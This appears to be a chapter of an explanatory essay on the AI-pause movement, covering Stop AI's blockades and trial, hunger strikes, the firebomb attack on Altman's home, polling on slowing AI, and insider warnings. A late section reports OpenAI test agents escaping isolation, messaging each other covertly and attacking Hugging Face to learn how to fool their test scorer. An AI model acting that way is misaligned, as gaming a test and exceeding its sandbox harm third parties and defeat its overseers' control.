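In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, and their willingness to go to jail is evidence that they are sincere and still respect the courts.

Stop AI member Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, said in November 2025 that the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED. A treaty or a federal law could easily take longer. An arrest draws attention quickly, and a trial obliges a judge and jury to listen. Stop AI hoped to ask "a jury of normal people" about the danger for the first time.

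The political scientist Holdo argues in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026) that citizens may even have a responsibility to disrupt. He draws on Clarissa Hayward's argument that disruptive protest makes people face injustices they would rather not know about. This is a good defence of protest in general, but it cannot show that the protesters are right about AI. People who are wrong about a coming catastrophe can feel as certain as people who are right, and a court has to apply the same law to both.

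### The blockades and the trial

Stop AI blocked a road outside OpenAI on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to one of the company's offices on 24 September and 21 October. Two of its members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, expected to stand trial in January 2025, but the first trial of a Stop AI member in San Francisco did not begin until June 2026.

In November 2025 a member of the defence team made national headlines by serving Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The court threw out the subpoena in December at the request of Altman's lawyers. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial began, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

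She went on trial without her two co-defendants. Kirchner had missed a hearing and disappeared. Police had arrested Reichstadter again in December for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises against a judge's order. He was free by June and spoke at a press conference before her trial.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to show that each of several conditions was more likely met than not. Kaufmyn would easily meet the condition that the defendant did not help to cause the emergency, but the others are harder to meet.

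| Condition | In favour of the blockade | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| There was an emergency that threatened serious harm | Leading AI researchers warn of extinction | Nobody could say when it would happen or which system would cause it |
| The defendant had no adequate legal alternative | New laws might come too late | Police offered to let the protest continue on the pavement, a few feet away |
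| The act did not create a greater danger | The protesters were peaceful and sat in plain view | A chained door can be dangerous in a fire |
| The defendant believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have agreed | She was willing to go to jail for it | Locking a closed office for a few hours was unlikely to prevent anything |

Stuart Russell, who signed several of the open letters, testified for the defence. An AI expert can help with the first condition but not much with the others.

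The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that Kaufmyn hardly denied the acts and said she had been trying to prevent a greater danger. The verdict does not show whether the jurors shared her fear of extinction, since they could have shared it and still decided that chaining the doors was the wrong response.

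The judge then dismissed the business-interference count because of free-speech concerns, Kaufmyn's lawyer said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August. She was probably the first person sentenced to jail for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for one, but Reichstadter had already spent time in a cell while awaiting trial.

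Protesters have seldom won with the necessity defence. In 2016 a judge in Washington State became the first in the United States to let climate activists argue necessity, but at the end of the trial he limited how the jury could use the argument. The jurors convicted the five defendants of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing a railway (Common Dreams, 2016). Federal courts on the west coast are stricter, because in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) an appeals court ruled that necessity can never excuse people who break a law to protest about something other than that law.

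California's Court of Appeal has also rejected the necessity defense in an animal-rights trespass case, but it left protesters a narrower argument. Some crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, require specific intent. According to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, defendants who honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made their conduct lawful may have lacked that intent. The defendant had legal opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor to support the claim of good faith.

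The jailing drew more publicity than the blockade or the trial. About 20 Stop AI members gathered for a press conference before the trial, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Two months later, reporters in Britain and Israel were writing about a 69-year-old woman in jail. Human Rights Research's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* called for the protection of peaceful protest, and Max Tegmark complained that she was going to jail while chief executives who warn that their products may cause extinction were not.

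Kaufmyn now wants to spend more time on politicians. She said Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A hunger strike usually breaks no law and harms only the striker. It puts pressure on an opponent who would be ashamed to let the striker suffer, or who fears that the public will sympathise. If the opponent ignores the strike and few people notice, the striker has to stop or risk dying.

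Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters at the start of September. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

A few days after Reichstadter started, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked for much less than Reichstadter did. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet lasted 16 days. DeepMind told reporters that safety was a priority but did not make the promise.

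Reichstadter was asking Amodei to renounce his own business, which a fast was unlikely to achieve. Hassabis could have met the London demand with a one-sentence statement, without immediate harm to his company. He has since supported a pause in principle, although there is no evidence that the strikers persuaded him. Trazzi later made a similar demand the sole demand of Stop the AI Race.

### Stop AI's break with Sam Kirchner

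Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, held the megaphone at the February 2025 blockade and called it an act of civil disobedience. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed he had made. The next day, Stop AI announced that he had assaulted a fellow member. It said his statements had made members fear he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, but that they still cared about him. Kirchner posted that he was no longer associated with the group.

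When Kaufmyn's trial opened in June 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since. At the press conference that morning, she looked into the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch.

Publishing such a warning was damaging for a tiny group with a trial coming up, so it is good evidence that Stop AI takes non-violence seriously. The episode also shows how little such a group can do, since it loses most of its influence over a member once it expels them.

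### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb over a fence at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he threw it and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They also say he had written about opposing AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

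Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but Ward was not pursuing it for the time being. On 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

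In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. They thought she might have been involved (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's Discord chat server, but PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member. An open chat server makes it easy for a volunteer movement to recruit, but its organisers know little about most of the people who post there. PauseAI can revoke a national group's licence, but it has no similar power over people who never joined one.

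### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

In a blog post soon after the attack, Altman shared a photograph of his family, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives, and mentioned a hostile article about him published a few days earlier, which readers took to be The New Yorker's investigation. He accepted that people have good reason to be anxious about AI, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

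Other critics blame the warnings themselves, arguing that if campaigners tell people that a few named executives will probably kill them and their children within three years, someone will eventually decide that force is self-defence. Some activists do talk this way. At the February blockade, Reichstadter claimed a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the safety nonprofit Evitable, said at the June press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Both men were calling for non-violent action, but most people think it is acceptable to use force against someone holding a gun to their head. Critics also cite Yudkowsky's willingness to see states bomb data centres that break a ban.

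Campaigners answer that a government enforcing a treaty differs from a man with a firebomb as a police force differs from a lynch mob. They add that a warning can be true even if a disturbed person acts on it. Some of the alarming language came from Altman himself, whose 2023 "lights out" remark Kaufmyn cited among her reasons for the blockade. If frightening forecasts cause attacks, the executives who make them share the responsibility.

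The critics are right that reasoning from extreme stakes can go wrong, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any act. But the same stakes make it worse to raise the chance of catastrophe, which violence would probably do. Violence cannot stop the work, because thousands of people in several companies and countries share the knowledge. An attack also makes officials less willing to meet campaigners, and a treaty depends on officials. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone therefore has more reason than most people to avoid violence.

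Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking as incitement only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast of extinction does not come close to meeting that test. Lawful speech can still be careless, and calling the people in a particular building murderers is more dangerous than saying that a technology could kill everyone. Campaigners could stop making such accusations without weakening their warnings about the technology. The attack on Altman's home provides little evidence about the effect of either, because if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, nobody can know whether milder language would have stopped him.

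### What radicals do to their moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors between 1957 and 1970 as black activists grew more radical. He called this a positive radical flank effect. A negative radical flank effect occurs when extremists discredit everyone who shares their cause.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests for causes such as animal rights and Black Lives Matter. Extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway or damaging property, reduced support for the movement. Participants thought the protesters' behaviour immoral, felt less connected to them and so identified less with the cause.

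In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They described animal-rights or climate movements to 2,772 people online, varying how extreme the radical group's tactics and aims were. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect. This is compatible with the earlier paper, since a radical group can make itself unpopular while increasing support for a moderate one.

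The best evidence from real protests comes from Britain. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established, moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, equivalent to about 37 of the people surveyed. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The researchers did not find a similar rise in support for climate policies. The study had no control group, so other news could have contributed to the change.

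This evidence does not show that violence helps. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), by Omar Wasow, compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s. Near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election. He studied riots in cities across the country, so his figures cannot predict the effect of one attack on one house, but the effect he found was the opposite of the one in the M25 study.

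The British result probably applies only weakly to AI. Just Stop Oil was already notorious, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. Few people have heard of Stop AI, and no moderate AI group is nearly as well known as Friends of the Earth, so most of the public has no radical and moderate groups to compare. A blockade that only one reporter covers cannot make PauseAI look moderate to millions of people. The effect is more plausible in a congressional office, where staff might meet someone asking for a safety-testing law the same week they read about Kaufmyn.

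The comparison also works only if people can tell the groups apart. British newspaper readers knew that Friends of the Earth had not blocked the M25. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI, which many people were hearing of for the first time, had to explain that the accused man was not a member. Stop the AI Race hopes to win over company employees, but they are an even harder audience, because those who have been through a lockdown may not want to listen to any protester outside.

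## What the public thinks about slowing AI

Most Americans have probably never heard of Stop AI or PauseAI, but nearly two-thirds think AI is developing too fast. Far fewer want to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, describes a public that would like to slow AI development without ending it.

People on all sides quote polls loosely, so it helps to distinguish four opinions: worry about AI, support for strict safety laws, support for a slower pace, and support for a ban on superintelligence. A driver can worry about losing work to AI without wanting any new law. Someone who wants strict safety laws may be happy for companies to go as fast as those laws allow, and someone who wants a slower pace may see no need to ban superintelligence.

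### Worry about AI

The newest large survey is from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried about AI moving too fast. Fears much more ordinary than extinction also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults, with a larger share expecting AI to harm the environment and school education over the next twenty years.

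Until the summer of 2026, the public's general attitude to AI had hardly changed. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%, so the differences could be due to chance.

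Answers to more specific questions changed more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share with no opinion fell by about half as much, so some of the rise may come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

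It is less clear what people have in mind when they answer. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI they thought of. Chatbots came first with 29%, while robots and science fiction together got 8%. Jobs are a common worry, and 63% told YouGov (2026) that month that AI would reduce the number available in the United States. CBS News found that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The same person can have both fears. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) was mainly afraid of self-driving trucks taking his job, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

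### Support for regulation

Regulation has the broadest and steadiest support. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July 2026 thought there was too little regulation. The figure was 65% among 1,330 adults in February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), which is too close to count as a change. When Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said it was not in March 2026, up from 69% in April 2025.

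In a Fox News poll in May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

The public has much less faith in the politicians who would write the rules. In a late September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trust in companies is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

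### Support for slowing down

AP-NORC also asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Two other pollsters had asked nearly the same question earlier in the year.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| YouGov (2026), 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
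| Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |

Almost the same share of people answered "too fast" in all three, even though far more were unsure in two of them. Most of the unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

Pew's October survey suggests that the Hugging Face break-in and the chief executives' calls for pacing changed some people's minds, although the table appears to show no change. The survey is better evidence than the table because Pew compared its results with its own earlier ones. Even a single pollster's figures can fluctuate, however. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a YouGov figure of 71% in the middle of May, and by the end of the month it was 65%.

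People who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily support a policy to slow it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 and 2025 letters, asked more directly about policy in its survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its longer analysis reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe.

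Those percentages add up to 137, so at least 37% of the sample supported both policies. Taken literally, the two conflict, because development cannot continue slowly and also stop immediately. Many people probably wanted caution in general and would have accepted either policy.

### Support for banning superintelligence

In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it described as better than people at almost any task, including science, planning and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% might not want a law against building it, and some might prefer that a government laboratory build it.

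Support for an actual bill looked higher. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covered a poll published a week after Sanders and Casar announced their plan. But the bill combines a ban with a pause, so the 68% figure doesn't measure support for each part separately.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and made them choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is very close to the pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

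| What people could choose | For the pause or ban | For the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

When the only alternative was no regulation, the ban drew about as much support as the Future of Life Institute's pause had. It lost two-thirds of that support when mandatory standards were also an option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting having no rules. That seems right, though a fifth of voters still preferred a ban when they could have strict standards instead. They are a small minority, but far more numerous than the members of any protest group.

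Both organisations published results that fit their aims. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition and reported majority support for a pause. The AI Policy Institute preferred regulation, which was the most popular answer in its survey. Neither needed to falsify anything, because the results depended mostly on the choice of questions.

### How wording changes the answer

Local data centres are an even clearer example because the AI Policy Institute kept the wording of one option fixed. When voters had to choose between no data centre and one without AI rules, 57% chose no data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules and worker retraining, only 38% chose no data centre.

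Most voters chose caution on AI even when a pollster mentioned China, the usual argument against a pause. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 chose careful development. That is well above the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, in response to a question that did not mention China.

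| | Fox News, December 2025 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | Careful development to manage risks | AI is developing too fast |
| Share choosing it | About 80% | 64% |
| Is China mentioned? | Yes, as a reason to hurry | No |
| Are benefits mentioned? | Only staying ahead | No |
| Is there a middle option? | No | Yes, "about right" |
| Who ran it? | A news channel | A news agency and a research institute |

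The Fox poll's lack of a middle option is a more likely reason for the gap than its mention of China, which does not make people more cautious. The 27% who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right would have had to pick a side in the Fox poll, and many of them could call today's pace careful. The word "careful" also appeals to people, since almost nobody wants careless development. Still, the comparison shows that rivalry with China has not led most voters to support a race.

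To measure how mentioning China or AI's benefits affects answers, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question, with the mention for one group and without it for the other. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities by 69% to 19%. Mentioning opportunities may have narrowed the second margin, but the questions also differed in other ways.

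Older experiments with randomised or matched groups show that changing one word in a question can greatly change people's answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question about free speech. When pollsters asked whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy, 62% of people said no. When they asked another group whether it should *forbid* such speeches, only 46% said yes, although the two answers mean the same thing.

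The word "ban" probably puts people off as much as "forbid" does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster reads it out without a competing one.

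A 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion on it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and most voters had probably not thought about it before Bryson Gillette's pollsters defined it for them. Their answers are real reactions to that definition, but one good counterargument might change them.

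In the dispute over the 2023 letter, Gebru and her co-authors claimed that talk of powerful digital minds distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three studies that randomly assigned 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about present harm, which was stronger throughout. This counts against the claim for ordinary readers, but the experiment did not test how journalists and legislators divide their limited time.

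### Party, age and sex

Worry about AI is less partisan than most subjects in American politics, but the gap between the parties may be growing. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, Donald Trump argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage, and Republican voters may have followed him. The polls used different methods, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

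Democrats and Republicans agree much more about keeping AI under control than about how fast to develop it. According to the AI Policy Institute, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Ortutay and Sanders also found broad agreement in both parties on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with other countries, while Democrats care more about the environment. A campaign against data centres is therefore likely to attract a more Democratic group of supporters than a campaign about losing control of AI.

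Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern was 41% among voters under 35 and 73% among those aged 65 and over. YouGov likewise found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. AP-NORC found the opposite, with people under 30 more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 or over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is rising.

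The polls differ in their samples as well as their questions. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use online panels that people volunteer to join, often for small rewards, while Pew and AP-NORC recruit people at random. In 2022, Pew tested volunteer panels by asking whether people had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said they did. Careless answers like these make a group look more evenly divided than it is. The AI Policy Institute reduced this problem by giving less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but the random samples are still more reliable. They suggest that young Americans, who use AI a lot, are now among the most negative about it.

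Women are more worried than men. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited.

### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the United States and Italy, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea.

People in much of Asia are even more hopeful. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the true gap may be smaller.

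These answers matter for any treaty because China would have to sign it, and its government faces less public pressure to slow down than America's does. But Ipsos asked about products. Someone in Chengdu who likes a translation app might still object to a machine that nobody can switch off, just as many Americans use chatbots but oppose superintelligence.

British opinion is closer to American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI wants such a law, so the caution about who pays for a poll applies here too.

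### Why so few people march

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last of 13 issues in salience, meaning how much voters cared about it compared with the others (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat. Bores would have gained from a higher ranking, which makes the low one more believable.

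This is compatible with the Fox News poll in which 77% called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. People can easily call an issue urgent when it is the only one in the question, but in a ranking they have to weigh AI against rent, hospital bills and immigration.

Low salience explains how most people can want AI to slow down while only a few hundred march for it. Take an invented city with a million adults, of whom 640,000 think AI is moving too fast. Suppose that 2% of them consider it their most important issue, one in ten of those hears about a march, and one in five who hear about it turns up:

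640,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 256 people

If the share who put AI first rose from 2% to 10%, the march would grow to 1,280 people, even if no one else came to think that AI was moving too fast. Organisers therefore have little to gain from persuading the remaining third of the public, and instead need the people who already agree with them to care more.

Politicians can make the same calculation. A senator who ignores a 64% majority loses few votes if hardly anyone in it chooses candidates based on AI. But a majority this large may suddenly matter after an accident. Among likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue. People are poor at predicting such things, but data centres have already made AI a concrete concern in places where residents worry about their electricity bills.

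### What a billion users show

More than a billion people use AI products. This shows that people find the products useful, though many also take it as proof that the public is on the developers' side. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of US adults who have used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

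But opinion became more negative over the same months, so wider use has not made people more favourable. Annenberg's pollsters found that 63% of heavy AI users want more regulation, only five points below the public as a whole. People can consistently use AI and want it regulated. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests. She was also frustrated with Trump for opposing regulation.

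Some people also use AI because an employer expects it or because their search engine now includes it. Their use is even weaker evidence of what they want companies to build next.

Widespread chatbot use is a bigger problem for campaigners if a pause would take chatbots away. Most proposals would leave existing chatbots running, so people can support a pause and keep using them. With today's verification tools, however, governments enforcing a treaty would probably have to shut down data centres temporarily. Support for a pause might be much lower if pollsters asked people whether they would give up the chatbot they use at work.

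## Employees who warned, and companies that promised to slow down

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040*.

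### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike resigned a month after Kokotajlo. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the work.

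Reporters exposed the exit agreements days later. Besides threatening people's shares, some agreements barred former employees from mentioning that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether someone who had left quietly was satisfied or bound by contract. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

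- not to use contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

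### What an insider's warning adds

Yudkowsky and other outsiders argue from published research, so anyone can check their reasoning. Employees may know how unreleased models behave, which safety tests the company skipped and what their colleagues say in private. Because they risk their income by speaking out, they are harder to dismiss as attention seekers. But confidentiality often keeps them from showing their evidence, so the public has to decide whether to trust them.

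A single resignation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the companies employ so many people. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers at a perfectly safe company had a 1% chance of quitting in alarm. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

It is more informative to know how many people leave, how much they knew, and whether the colleagues who stay think they are wrong.

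### February 2026: Anthropic changes its pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular risk reports. It would consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

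In the earlier game between Meridian and Castellan, the company that pauses alone gets the worst score. Anthropic was no longer promising to pause alone. Dropping that promise is reasonable if a lone pause achieves nothing, but the promise was valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did.

### July 2026: the attack on Hugging Face

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate what its agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

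OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments.

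METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Early accounts had described them as looking for the answers to the test, but within hours they had worked out how to produce a valid answer to any of the problems. However, they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

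The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The incident supports two of the opponents' claims. Many agents identified the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, which is a failure of alignment. OpenAI also failed to monitor them, and an outside company detected the intrusion first. The incident is weaker evidence on whether such agents would seek power for its own sake, since these were trying to pass a test.

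One of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stood by its conclusions.

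METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when airlines cannot refuse the board or edit its findings.

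### September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

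He argued that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building them sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

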